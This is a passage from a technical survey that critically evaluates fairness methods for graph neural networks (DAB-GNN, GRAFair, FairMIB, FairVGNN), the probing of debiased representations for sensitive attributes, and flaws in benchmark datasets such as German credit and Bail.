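A penalty can compare the groups' entire score distributions instead of their means. In the equal-means example, the Wasserstein-1 distance between these distributions is 0.35, because each score of 0.55 has to move by 0.35 to reach either 0.9 or 0.2.

Lee, Shin and Kim (2024), in *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing*, built this distance into DAB-GNN, which computes three vectors for each person:

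- The attribute vector comes from a GNN that ignores the real links and instead connects people with similar features.
- The structure vector comes from a GNN that uses the real links but replaces the features with learned values that start out random.
- The interaction vector is what remains after an MLP combines the other two and the model subtracts them from the result.

The classifier receives all three kinds of vector. The loss is L_C + αL_fh + βL_bco, where L_fh adds up the Wasserstein-1 distances between the groups for all three kinds. L_bco pushes the three kinds apart so that each captures a different source of bias.

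Computing the distance exactly is too slow, so Lee and colleagues use the approximation from EDITS, in which small networks learn to tell the groups apart. DAB-GNN therefore trains additional models against the encoder, which makes the distinction between a penalty and an adversary less clear than it appears from the formula.

L_fh is also computed separately for each kind of vector, while the classifier uses them together. It can therefore miss the pair of features described earlier, which reveal the group only in combination, if one is in the attribute vector and the other is in the structure vector. The interaction vector may not reveal them either, because the MLP can learn to make it zero.

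A small distance does not ensure a small ΔSP either. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, the distance is 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.5 gives a ΔSP of 1. The distance also shrinks with the vectors, so an encoder can lower L_fh by making them smaller while the classifier enlarges its weights to compensate.

The ablation results nevertheless suggest that L_fh is useful. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

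| Dataset | ΔSP, three-layer GCN | ΔSP, DAB-GNN without L_fh | ΔSP, DAB-GNN | AUC without L_fh | AUC, DAB-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 32.83 | 9.50 | 1.12 | 77.68 | 80.56 |
| Recidivism | 8.13 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 94.24 | 93.41 |
| Credit defaulter | 12.18 | 2.59 | 0.44 | 64.08 | 71.41 |
| Pokec-n | 17.19 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 73.62 | 73.68 |
| Pokec-z | 10.91 | 4.59 | 0.67 | 75.39 | 74.85 |

Adding L_fh reduced ΔSP by 2 to 8 points and never lowered AUC by more than 0.8. On Credit defaulter, removing L_bco raised ΔSP more than removing L_fh did, to 5.98, even though L_bco does not use the sensitive attribute. Some of the difference between versions may therefore come from settings that suit the full method best.

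Other researchers had mixed results with DAB-GNN. On Pokec-n, Ye and colleagues measured a ΔSP of 1.96, slightly higher than the 1.68 they measured for a plain GCN. On Bail, Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues measured a ΔSP of 11.7, with a standard deviation of 10.9, and an AUC of 80, compared with 94 for a GCN. They trained DAB-GNN on 100 labelled people for 100 epochs, while Lee and colleagues used half the dataset and 1,000 epochs. The method may therefore need much more data and training than a GCN.

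### Information bottlenecks

An information bottleneck limits how much a representation can contain about the input, in the hope that the network will keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck*, applied the idea to graphs in GRAFair. Their starting point is to minimize

I(S; Z) + I(G; Z | S, Y) − αI(Y; Z | S)

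Here G is the graph, Z the representations, S the sensitive attributes and Y the labels. The three terms measure the information in Z about S, the information in Z unrelated to S or Y, and the information in Z about Y that S does not provide.

Because the encoder computes Z from G alone, the total information splits into parts:

I(G; Z) = I(S; Z) + I(Y; Z | S) + I(G; Z | S, Y)

Substituting this into the objective gives I(G; Z) − βI(Y; Z | S), with β = α + 1. The separate term for the group has disappeared, so GRAFair never has to estimate I(S; Z). Its training loss is the average over people of

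KL(p(z | G) ‖ N(0, 1)) − β log p(y | z, s)

For each coordinate of z, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, then draws a random value from the normal distribution they define. The KL term is zero if that distribution is the standard normal, in which case the value is pure noise. With the spread at 1, the term is 0.5 when the mean is 1 and rises to 2 when the mean is 2, so it penalizes every piece of information the encoder passes on.

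During training, the decoder receives the group s together with z. Encoding the group in z as well would increase the KL term without helping the decoder, so training pushes the encoder to leave it out. Training does not push the encoder to remove a proxy that also predicts the label within each group. If income predicts repayment among both men and women, keeping income in z lowers the loss, even if men earn more on average.

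Unlike an adversary's loss, the KL term gives an upper bound on how much information about S leaks into Z, since I(S; Z) ≤ I(G; Z) ≤ average KL. In practice the bound is too loose to help. Predicting an evenly split label with 90% accuracy takes at least 0.53 bits, so the average KL must be at least that large. If those 0.53 bits were instead information about which of two equal-sized groups a node belongs to, they would allow a ΔSP of 0.8, as in the example of the copied neighbourhood.

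Zhang and colleagues loosen the constraint on information further by setting β, the weight on the prediction loss, between 100 and 1,000. At 1,000, adding 1.4 bits of information (one unit of KL) reduces the total loss whenever it lowers the prediction loss by more than 0.001.

The ablations show that compression alone does not specifically remove information about the sensitive group. On Bail, the full method had a ΔSP of 1.2, compared with 8.5 for a GCN. Removing the KL term raised the method's ΔSP to 5.3. Keeping the KL term but not giving the sensitive attribute s to the decoder raised it to 13.1, which is worse than the GCN.

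Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, extended this loss in FairMIB. Three encoders process the features without links, the links without features, and features that have spread over several steps. The loss is

L_C + λ_KL × (sum of the three KL terms − γ log p(y | z, s)) + λ_con × L_con

L_con makes a person's three vectors more similar to each other and less similar to other people's vectors. Liu and colleagues recommend weights between 0.00001 and 0.001 for both compression and L_con, so compression has a small weight here too.

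Before spreading the features, FairMIB multiplies each person's features by 1/P(s | x), where P(s | x) is the estimated probability of their own group given their features. Statisticians use such weights to balance people's contributions to an average, but multiplying the features themselves can create bias. Suppose 20% of people are in group 1 and income is unrelated to group. The weights are then 5 in group 1 and 1.25 in group 0, so an income of 40 becomes 200 in group 1 and 50 in group 0.

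Liu and colleagues ran all three representation penalties on the same data. The table gives ΔSP, with AUC in brackets.

| Dataset | GCN | DAB-GNN | GRAFair | FairMIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 33.75 (73.5) | 1.19 (66.6) | 0.91 (70.3) | 0.38 (65.6) |
| Bail | 6.94 (87.4) | 0.92 (89.1) | 1.32 (88.7) | 1.23 (89.2) |
| Credit defaulter | 12.53 (72.8) | 0.67 (71.3) | 1.06 (72.0) | 0.40 (73.5) |
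| Pokec-z | 4.21 (72.4) | 1.55 (72.0) | 1.41 (69.1) | 0.69 (73.2) |
| Pokec-n | 2.83 (72.1) | 1.57 (73.1) | 3.22 (72.3) | 1.12 (73.3) |

The Bail results are the most persuasive because all three methods reduced ΔSP by more than 5 points and kept AUC above the GCN's. They also support GRAFair's originally reported ΔSP on Bail, but its F1 was only 80 in this comparison, compared with 92 originally. On Pokec-n, GRAFair did not improve on the GCN.

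The German credit results are much weaker evidence. Three reduced versions of FairMIB had an accuracy of 70.00% and an F1 of 82.35 in all five runs, which are the scores of a model that labels everyone a good risk. The full method's accuracy was only 0.24 points higher. A model that labels everyone the same would have a ΔSP of 0, but the paper lists values between 0.42 and 0.87 for the three versions, so some of these figures must be wrong.

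GRAFair shows signs of the same collapse on the Credit defaulter dataset. With GraphSAGE, its F1 was 87.6, which is also what a model would score by giving everyone the positive label, since 78% of people have it. Neither flipping the age band nor adding noise to the features changed any prediction.

### Choosing the weight

A constant prediction brings every penalty on predictions to zero, so a very large weight can push any network towards one. How quickly this happens depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the classification loss near its minimum is c(g − g₀)², where g is the gap in mean scores and g₀ the gap without a penalty. Adding λ|g| gives

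g = g₀ − λ/(2c), or 0 if λ is at least 2cg₀

With c = 5 and g₀ = 0.1, λ = 0.5 halves the gap and λ = 1 removes it. A squared penalty, λg², would give g = cg₀/(c + λ), so the gap would shrink as λ grows but never reach zero.

Penalty weights cannot be compared directly between methods. For two groups of equal size, FairGNN's recommended covariance weights of 5 to 20 are equivalent to weights of 1.25 to 5 on the gap itself. DAB-GNN worked best with a weight above 60 on L_fh, which measures distances between vectors rather than between probabilities. In GRAFair, β multiplies the prediction term, so a larger value means less compression. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 50,000 on Bail, predictions improved, but fairness neither rose nor fell steadily.

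On German credit, Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues tried 100 combinations of EOSP's two weights, α and β. Setting both to 0.9 gave a ΔSP of 0.00 but a ΔEO of 8.2, while α = 0.04 and β = 0.5 gave a ΔSP of 3.1 and a ΔEO of 0.03. Balanced accuracy was highest with β = 0.8, yet an automated search selected β = 0.01. A quarter of this dataset is 250 people. If a third of them are women, changing the decision for one woman moves ΔSP by more than a point, so luck probably explains much of the best combination's result.

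A trade-off curve plots accuracy against ΔSP for a range of penalty weights, while a row in a table gives one point on that curve. A table listing only the largest weight in Zhao and Gordon's census experiment would have made the method appear to require a large loss of accuracy, although a much smaller weight reduced ΔSP by nearly as much with little loss. Plotting curves for two methods also shows which is more accurate at the same ΔSP. A table with one row per method can't show this when one method has higher accuracy and the other has lower ΔSP.

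The curve's usefulness depends on how accuracy is measured. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on Credit defaulter, a plain GCN had an accuracy of 75.7% and a ΔSP of 14.6. Replacing a random half of its decisions with the positive label would raise accuracy to about 77% and halve ΔSP, so the curve would show an improvement in both. The harm would appear only in the false positive rate, which would rise from 46% to 73%.

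Random replacement is therefore a useful baseline. In the same experiments, DAB-GNN had a false positive rate of 78% and a ΔSP of 1.6. Randomly replacing enough of the GCN's decisions to reach that false positive rate would give a ΔSP of about 5.9, so DAB-GNN did better than random replacement. FairSIN had a lower ΔSP of 0.5 but did worse than random replacement, which would give less than 0.1 at FairSIN's false positive rate of 99.8%.

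## Whether the group can still be recovered after debiasing

A classifier can make fair decisions from a representation z that still contains information about the group, so checking whether FairGNN, NIFTY or EDITS removed that information requires testing z itself.

### Training a fresh classifier on frozen representations

The direct test has three steps:

1. Finish the debiasing and freeze the network, so that z no longer changes.
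2. Train a new classifier (a probe, or attacker) to predict the true sensitive attribute s from z.
3. Measure its accuracy on people it was not trained on, and compare the result with always guessing the larger group.

About 73% of the players in the NBA dataset are American, so a probe can reach 73% accuracy by guessing "American" every time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two groups, avoids this problem because a constant guess always scores 50%. A formula from McNamara and colleagues also links balanced accuracy to fairness. If a probe has a balanced accuracy of b, some classifier on z has a ΔSP of at least 2b − 1, so a probe that reaches 60% shows that a ΔSP of 0.2 is possible.

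A probe that recovers the group from z proves that z contains information about it, but a probe can fail just because it is too weak, so failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

On a graph, an attacker may also see the representations of a user's neighbours, so testing one representation at a time can understate how much sensitive information leaks. Suppose a probe predicts each Pokec-z user's region with 56% accuracy. If a user has 19 neighbours and 95% of them live in the user's region, the prediction for each neighbour matches the user's region about 55% of the time. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over the 19 predictions would be right about 68% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because neighbours' representations share inputs.

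### Why defeating the training adversary is weak evidence

An adversary can fail because the representation z keeps changing. Suppose z is 1 for everyone in group 1 and −1 for everyone in group 0. The adversary learns that positive values mean group 1, so the encoder reverses the signs and the adversary is wrong about everyone. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder reverses the signs again. The adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, yet a new classifier trained on any frozen version of z would identify everyone's group.

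FairGNN has a second weakness, because Dai and Wang's linear adversary can detect only differences between the groups' average representations. FairGNN's own classifier is also linear, so equal average representations still give the groups the same average score before it is converted to a probability. This guarantee no longer holds if a later user trains an MLP on h.

A recovery test also needs the true group labels. FairGNN's adversary trains mostly on estimated labels, so it can fail to predict those even when the true labels can still be predicted from h.

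### What a fresh classifier found in text

The best-known demonstration comes from text. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary with one hidden layer to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the network's representation. Each group made up half the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

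During training on sentiment, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to about 50% and stayed there, measuring 49.0% after 50 epochs. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. The table shows the new classifier's percentage accuracy for networks trained with and without an adversary.

| Main task | Attribute | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
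| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the race signal in the sentiment network but only about a sixth of the gender signal, although both adversaries ended with scores near 50%. The adversary's score was therefore a poor measure of how much information remained. The race results may be unusually strong, since the race labels came partly from the words people used.

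Overfitting does not explain the gap. On tweets the network had never seen, recovery of race rose to 59.7%, and fresh classifiers also succeeded on held-out parts of the adversary's own training data. Elazar and Goldberg then tried stronger adversaries. Using two at once raised recovery of race from 56.0% to 57.4%, using five lowered it to 54.8%, and with ten the network could not learn its main task. Giving the adversary a much larger hidden layer reduced recovery of gender, but not of race in the sentiment network.

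They concluded that researchers should check every debiased representation with a separately trained classifier. Gupta and colleagues did so for census and patient records in 2021 and found information that the original adversary had missed. Graph researchers adopted adversarial training more readily than this check. The main results for FairGNN, and for a later method designed specifically to prevent leakage, are accuracy and gaps between groups.

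### FairVGNN: masking features that become proxies

That method is FairVGNN. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* that message passing can turn a harmless-looking feature into a proxy for the sensitive attribute. In the six-person graph at the start, for example, averaging raises the correlation between the feature and group membership from 0.46 to 0.93.

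On German credit, the seventh feature was almost unrelated to gender before propagation but highly correlated with it afterward. On Credit defaulter, correlations changed little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Credit's higher homophily (0.96, compared with 0.80 for German credit), but the correlation doubled in the six-person graph, which has a homophily of 0.86. A more likely reason is that Credit's links join people with similar payment records, so averaging hardly changes their features.

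To test whether this matters, they removed the four features most correlated with s, measuring correlation on either the original feature values or the values after propagation. The table shows ΔSP on German credit, in percentage points.

| Model | No masking | Ranked before propagation | Ranked after propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 29.26 | 8.25 | 6.58 |
| GCN | 35.17 | 11.39 | 8.29 |
| GIN | 13.56 | 3.01 | 1.46 |

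Masking clearly helped, but the benefit of the second ranking is less certain. The plain GCN's ΔSP had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across runs, much more than the 3.1-point improvement. The second ranking also helped the MLP, which does not propagate features, so propagation cannot fully explain the improvement. On Credit, masking four of the 13 features lowered the GCN's ΔSP only from 12.9 to 12.0 with either ranking.

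FairVGNN learns which features to mask, in a loop with four parts:

1. **Masking:** A generator learns a probability of keeping each column of X. It samples ten masks, each of which sets some columns to 0. A smooth approximation to this random choice allows training by gradient descent.
2. **Encoding:** A GNN computes representations from the masked features and the original links.
3. **Adversary:** A discriminator learns to predict s from these representations. The generator then changes the masks to reduce (d − 0.5)² + α‖m − 1‖², where d is the discriminator's predicted probability and m is the mask. The second term discourages unnecessary masking. The encoder also learns to hide the group from the discriminator.
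4. **Weight clamping:** The method limits the first-layer weights for column j to between −εp_j and εp_j, where p_j is the share of masks that keep the column.

If ε is 0.1 and two of the ten masks keep a column, the column's weights are limited to a magnitude of 0.02, so a weight of −0.07 becomes −0.02. The discriminator's input is the representations after propagation, so the masks can adjust to features that become proxies only through propagation.

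Wang and colleagues prove that the adversarial game reaches statistical parity at its optimum. Like FairGNN's theorem, the proof assumes an adversary of unlimited power, but their discriminator has a single linear layer. A second theorem concerns clamping in a one-layer encoder. If a share χ of each person's neighbourhood belongs to their own group, the distance between the groups' average representations is

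‖(2χ − 1)WΔμ‖

where W is the weight matrix and Δμ the difference between the groups' average features. Smaller weights reduce this distance, but they also reduce the spread within each group, and a later layer can enlarge its own weights to compensate, as with EDITS.

The table shows results without and with FairVGNN, in per cent.

| Dataset | Backbone | ΔSP | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
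| German credit | GCN | 35.17 → 1.71 | 74.11 → 72.41 | 73.44 → 70.16 |
| German credit | GraphSAGE | 24.30 → 1.36 | 75.74 → 73.84 | 72.24 → 70.00 |
| Credit defaulter | GCN | 12.86 → 5.02 | 73.87 → 71.34 | 73.67 → 78.04 |
| Credit defaulter | GraphSAGE | 15.65 → 4.94 | 74.58 → 74.05 | 75.28 → 79.94 |
| Bail | GCN | 7.35 → 6.53 | 87.08 → 85.68 | 84.56 → 84.73 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 2.16 → 1.14 | 90.71 → 91.56 | 86.72 → 88.41 |

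The large reductions in ΔSP on German credit may come partly from the models giving nearly everyone the same decision. Accuracy on that dataset, like the GCN's accuracy on Credit, is about what a constant prediction would give. The AUC stayed above 70 in both cases, so the scores still distinguished between people even if the decisions rarely differed. A model with nearly constant decisions can have a very small ΔSP while its representations still reveal the group. On Bail, where this problem does not arise, ΔSP fell by only about a point.

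With a GCN on Credit, ΔSP was 6.9 without the learned masks, 9.1 without clamping and 11.9 without either, so both parts of the method seem to help there. On German credit, removing both gave 7.7, still far below the plain GCN's 35.2, so most of the improvement probably came from training the encoder against the discriminator or from other differences in training. None of these experiments measured how well a newly trained classifier could recover the group.

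### Measured recovery from debiased graphs

Very few published studies, if any, appear to report how often the group can be recovered from FairGNN, NIFTY or EDITS representations. In the FairMIB paper, Liu and colleagues argue that earlier methods leave some sensitive information in the representation, but their main comparison with these three methods measures accuracy and gaps between groups.

Those gaps do imply a minimum recovery rate. By McNamara and colleagues' formula, someone who sees only the decisions can predict the group with a balanced accuracy of (1 + ΔSP)/2. In the original GCN experiments, this is 56.2% for NIFTY and 54.6% for EDITS on Credit, and 50.5% for FairGNN on Pokec-z. The true rates could be much higher, because z can contain far more information than a yes/no decision.

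The closest direct tests are of another method, MAPPING (Song and Palanisamy, 2024), which debiases the data before training, as EDITS does. MAPPING first deletes the sensitive attribute and the features most closely associated with it, then reweights the remaining features using an adversary and a penalty on distance covariance. Unlike ordinary covariance, distance covariance is zero only if the features and the group are independent. Because it treats all the features jointly, it would detect the pair of features that match in one group and differ in the other. Finally, MAPPING learns a weight for each link and removes those with low weights.

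As with EDITS, shrinking the features can lower MAPPING's distance covariance penalty without hiding any sensitive information. MAPPING limits this by also penalizing changes to the features. Distance correlation, the normalized version of distance covariance, does not depend on the features' overall scale.

Song and Palanisamy then simulated an attacker who has the edited features, the links, the labels and the sensitive attribute of 0.3% to 20% of people. The attacker trains a one-layer GCN to predict the attribute for everyone else. This attack tests the published data rather than a network's representations.

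On artificial graphs, replacing biased features and links with unbiased ones lowered the attack's accuracy by about 10%. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing that always guessing the larger group would be right 80% of the time for one attribute (500 and 2,000 people) and 72% for the other (700 and 1,800). On German credit, Song and Palanisamy report that MAPPING limited the attack, mainly by changing the features, since it removed few links. They did not run the attack on FairGNN, NIFTY or EDITS, which they compared only on accuracy and group gaps.

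A stronger attack gave a less favourable result for debiasing. In *Taipan*, Song and Palanisamy (2026) trained an attacker on a separate graph whose sensitive attributes were known, then adapted it to a target graph whose attributes were hidden. The attacker tried to infer several attributes of each person at once. After MAPPING had debiased Pokec-z, it got every attribute right for 50.8% of users, compared with 50.1% to 56.3% on the original graph, depending on which GNN the attacker used.

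They also measured the distance correlation between the sensitive attributes and the representations from a simple two-layer GCN. MAPPING reduced it from 0.33 to 0.15 on Pokec-z, but this large drop did little to stop the attack. On Pokec-n, it fell only from 0.116 to 0.111.

The table of defences in *Taipan* labels the MAPPING rows "FairGNN", so readers could mistake them for a test of Dai and Wang's method. *Taipan* also gives weights of 0.000035 and 0.0001 for what appear to be MAPPING's two distance-covariance penalties, whereas values between 1,000 and 100,000 worked best in the MAPPING paper. If the *Taipan* weights are not misprints, the penalties had almost no effect and the test understates how much sensitive information MAPPING can hide.

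### Whether unused information matters

One response to these findings is that information left in a representation does no harm unless a classifier uses it. *FairNVT* (2026), a method for image classifiers, is partly based on this idea. It puts sensitive information in a separate embedding, adds random noise to that embedding, and combines the result with the embedding used for the main task. A fairness loss then discourages the classifier from relying on the sensitive information that remains.

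Attacking networks could still recover some of the attribute. Increasing their depth from three to ten hidden layers raised their accuracy by only about 1%. This suggests that larger networks recover little more than smaller ones, but it doesn't show that little information remains. Averaging several noisy copies of the sensitive embedding made recovery easier because it cancelled some of the noise. Message passing could also make recovery easier if a graph method hid the group by adding independent noise to each person's features.

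The argument is sound for a bank that keeps z private, uses it for one decision and checks that decision for fairness. Only the decision affects applicants, and removing everything related to the group from z could make the decision less accurate. The bank would still need to repeat the check whenever it retrained the classifier or moved the cut-off.

A classifier with a low ΔSP on one task doesn't guarantee a low ΔSP when someone reuses z for another. Suppose z consists of a person's region and a credit signal unrelated to it. A loan classifier that uses only the signal has a ΔSP of 0, even though z contains the region. An advertiser then uses z to predict who will click on a job advertisement, and shows it only to those people. In one region 70% of people would click, and in the other 30% would. If the credit signal is unrelated to clicking, the most accurate classifier predicts that everyone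 in the first region will click and no one in the second will, so its ΔSP is 1.

This objection matters most for EDITS, whose edited graph is meant for training any GNN, and for NIFTY, which Agarwal and colleagues present as a way to learn representations. It matters less for a FairGNN model used for only one prediction task.

Disclosure is a separate concern, because an attacker can use information that the classifier ignores. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) distinguishes attacks that infer an attribute from a model's predictions from those that use its embeddings. Exact parity stops an attacker from learning the group from a yes/no decision alone. It does not protect the underlying scores, whose distributions can differ between the two groups, or embeddings that a company shares with a partner.

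Removing group information from z protects people only if the attacker cannot get the original data. Anyone with the Pokec-z features and links, plus the regions of 200 users, could train the same estimator that FairGNN uses and predict other users' regions fairly well without seeing the representations.

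## Test datasets, scores and stopping rules

Published comparisons of FairGNN, NIFTY and EDITS mostly use the same few graphs and scores, and they test one saved version of each trained network. The choice of graphs, scores or saved version can make a method look better or worse than it is.

### Graphs made from tables

German credit, Bail and Credit defaulter started as ordinary tables, with a row for each person and no record of who knew whom. Agarwal and colleagues created the links by measuring how similar people's rows are:

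similarity = 1 / (1 + distance)

The distance is a Minkowski distance, a family that includes ordinary straight-line distance. Two people are linked if their similarity is at least 80% of the maximum in German credit, 60% in Bail and 70% in Credit defaulter. For example, if the maximum is 0.8, the 80% rule links people whose similarity is at least 0.64, which means their rows are at most 0.56 apart.

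Anyone who has the table can recompute these links, so they add no information. If people's records are independent, a client's neighbours also provide no information about the client's label beyond the client's own features. Averaging over similar people can still reduce noise when there is little training data, but it also blurs differences between them. For a Bail defendant with the average number of links, a GCN layer gives the defendant's own record only about 3% of the weight. In Pokec, by contrast, the links are friendships, which the users' profiles do not record.

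In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024) counted the links in each graph by label and group. Their counts imply that 59% of the links in German credit join clients with the same label. Since 70% of clients are good risks, random links would do so 58% of the time. The shares are 74% in Credit defaulter, compared with 66% by chance, and 78% in Bail, compared with 53%. The Bail links follow the labels only because the features already predict the labels.

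### An MLP that ignores the links

If the links add little, an MLP, which ignores them, should do about as well as a graph neural network. Qian and colleagues tested this by tuning an MLP, a GCN, FairGNN and NIFTY on each dataset and choosing the final version of each by the same rule. Each table cell shows accuracy and then ΔSP, both in per cent and averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
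|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 71.4 / 7.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 70.4 / 4.8 |
| Bail | 88.1 / 0.8 | 84.5 / 7.4 | 84.5 / 7.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 |
| Credit defaulter | 76.9 / 2.3 | 73.6 / 11.5 | 73.4 / 4.4 | 73.5 / 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 2.4 | 64.5 / 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 5.8 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 | 72.0 / 2.0 | 70.3 / 1.9 | 62.4 / 6.2 |

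The clearest result is on Bail, where the MLP had an accuracy of 88.13% and a ΔSP of 0.76, compared with 84.50% and 7.32 for FairGNN, and 77.68% and 5.04 for NIFTY. Someone who only wanted accurate predictions with a small parity gap would have no reason to build and debias this graph.

The MLP's advantage on Bail does not extend to equal opportunity, since all four models had a ΔEO between 4.2 and 4.5. The share of defendants with the positive label differs by 7.5 points between the two groups, so a classifier that made no errors would have a ΔSP of 7.5, about the same as the GCN's.

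On German credit, FairGNN and NIFTY both had a smaller ΔSP than the MLP, so Qian and colleagues are wrong that the MLP beats both fairness methods on every measure for the three table-based graphs. On Pokec and NBA, the GCN was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the MLP, which counts against their conclusion that all six graphs lack useful links.

On Pokec, the two fairness methods lost most or all of this gain. FairGNN on Pokec-z was only 0.8 points more accurate than the MLP, with a similar ΔSP. Dai and Wang had reported an accuracy of 70.0% and a ΔSP of 0.9 for FairGNN. The plain GCN's ΔSP on Pokec-z was also only about half of what they had found, so there was less for a fairness method to remove.

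### New datasets in which links matter

Qian and colleagues then built seven datasets in which links should improve accuracy and increase bias. Two are synthetic, with 5,000 people each. Every person has a group, a label and 48 features. Half of the features are drawn around a mean that depends on the label, and half around a mean that depends on the group. The chance of a link between two people depends on the groups and labels of both.

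These link probabilities control which people a GNN classifies well. In the second dataset, Syn-2, two people from group 0 with positive labels have a 0.8% chance of a link, compared with 0.5% for two such people from group 1. The GCN correctly identified 88.5% of the positives in group 0 but only 64.4% in group 1, which gives a ΔEO of 24. In group 0, 56% of people have positive labels, compared with 44% in group 1, so even a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of about 12.

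The other new datasets are two graphs from Twitter and edited versions of German credit, Bail and Credit defaulter. The table again shows accuracy and ΔSP.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 87.0 / 11.0 | 85.1 / 1.8 | 80.2 / 15.8 |
| Syn-2 | 71.0 / 10.5 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 74.7 / 1.2 | 73.1 / 31.9 |
| New German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 18.9 | 74.4 / 4.3 |
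| New Bail | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 91.6 / 9.3 | 80.5 / 5.4 |
| New Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 75.7 / 6.9 |
| Sport | 66.9 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 81.1 | 94.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 70.2 |
| Occupation | 78.6 / 21.4 | 81.7 / 25.2 | 80.9 / 22.8 | 78.1 / 20.9 |

On Syn-2, FairGNN lowered the GCN's ΔSP from 22.04 to 1.17 and was still more accurate than the MLP, while NIFTY raised ΔSP to 31.87. The way the features were made may explain much of this difference. The groups differ in their average features, which a linear adversary like FairGNN's can detect. NIFTY flips only the recorded attribute, leaving 24 proxies in place. The proxies explain why NIFTY would fail to reduce ΔSP, but not why ΔSP rose.

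The edited graphs are less realistic because Qian and colleagues used the labels to choose which links to change. In German credit, they removed 4,000 links between men with different labels and added 2,500 links between clients of the same gender with the same label. This raised the share of same-label links from 59% to 75% and the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 82.1%. The new links partly reveal the test clients' labels, which a bank would not know when deciding.

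They made a similar change to Credit defaulter by removing links between people in the same age band who had different labels. The text gives the number of links removed as 30,000, but the link counts before and after differ by 300,000.

The links in the Twitter graphs are real. Sport contains 3,508 basketball and baseball players, and two players are linked if one follows the other. The features come from a language model's representation of five tweets per player. The sensitive attribute is race (Black or white), and the label is the player's sport. About 92% of one racial group and 7% of the other have the positive label.

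Zhao and Gordon's theorem implies that with a ΔSP of 0 on Sport, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 85.5%. The groups are almost equal in size, so overall accuracy could not exceed about 57%, compared with the GCN's 95%. The MLP's ΔSP of 30 is relatively low mainly because the MLP misclassifies a third of the players. The GCN's ΔEO is only 3.5 points, so by that measure there is little unfairness to remove. Sport is therefore a poor test of whether a method can reduce ΔSP without losing too much accuracy.

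Occupation is a better test. The task is to predict whether a Twitter user works in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The positive label applies to 49% of one group and 16% of the other, so by the theorem, a classifier can reach parity with an accuracy of up to 83%, slightly above the GCN's. Yet FairGNN lowered ΔSP by only 2.5 points. NIFTY lowered it by 4.4 points but was less accurate than the MLP.

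### Calling everyone a good risk

Several debiased models scored close to a model that classifies everyone as a good risk on German credit. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the data cover 700 good and 300 bad credits from 1973 to 1975. Bad credits were heavily oversampled and made up a much smaller share of the bank's actual credits. The repository also lists severe coding errors in the widely used version of the dataset.

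Suppose a model calls all 1,000 clients good risks. It is right about 700 of them, so its accuracy is 70%. Its precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is 0.7, and its recall, the share of positives that it finds, is 1. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.824

Both gaps are 0, because everyone gets the same decision. FairGNN's results in Qian and colleagues' comparison are close to these values.

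| Model | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone a good risk | 70.0 | 82.4 | 0 | 0 |
| FairGNN | 69.84 | 82.11 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| GCN | 71.52 | 80.01 | 36.67 | 28.78 |

FairGNN's ΔSP had a standard deviation of 3.15, larger than its mean. Since ΔSP cannot be negative, most of the five runs were probably close to 0 and one was much higher.

A single score that combines accuracy and ΔSP can still favor a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* uses √((1 − accuracy)² + ΔSP²), the distance from a perfect result, so lower is better. Predicting that everyone is a good risk scores 0.30, compared with 0.46 for the GCN.

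A bank would not want a model that approves everyone, even though this constant prediction gives a good F1. The dataset comes with a table of costs, reproduced in *German Credit dataset* (Hofmann, 1994), in which approving a bad client costs 5 and rejecting a good one costs 1. Approving everyone therefore costs 300 × 5 = 1,500, more than twice the 700 that rejecting everyone costs.

Constant predictions also seem to explain the MLP's apparent advantage on Credit defaulter. Predicting positive for everyone gives an accuracy of 77.88% and a ΔSP of 0. Suppose four of the MLP's five runs did this, and the fifth had an accuracy of 73.0% and a ΔSP of 11.3. The averages and standard deviations would then be 76.9 ± 1.94 and 2.26 ± 4.52, almost exactly what Qian and colleagues report (76.91 ± 1.94 and 2.26 ± 4.51). Their F1 and ΔEO fit the same pattern. The fifth run, the only one that distinguished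 between people, would have had about the same ΔSP as the GCN, which averaged 11.5.

### Why AUC can miss a constant decision

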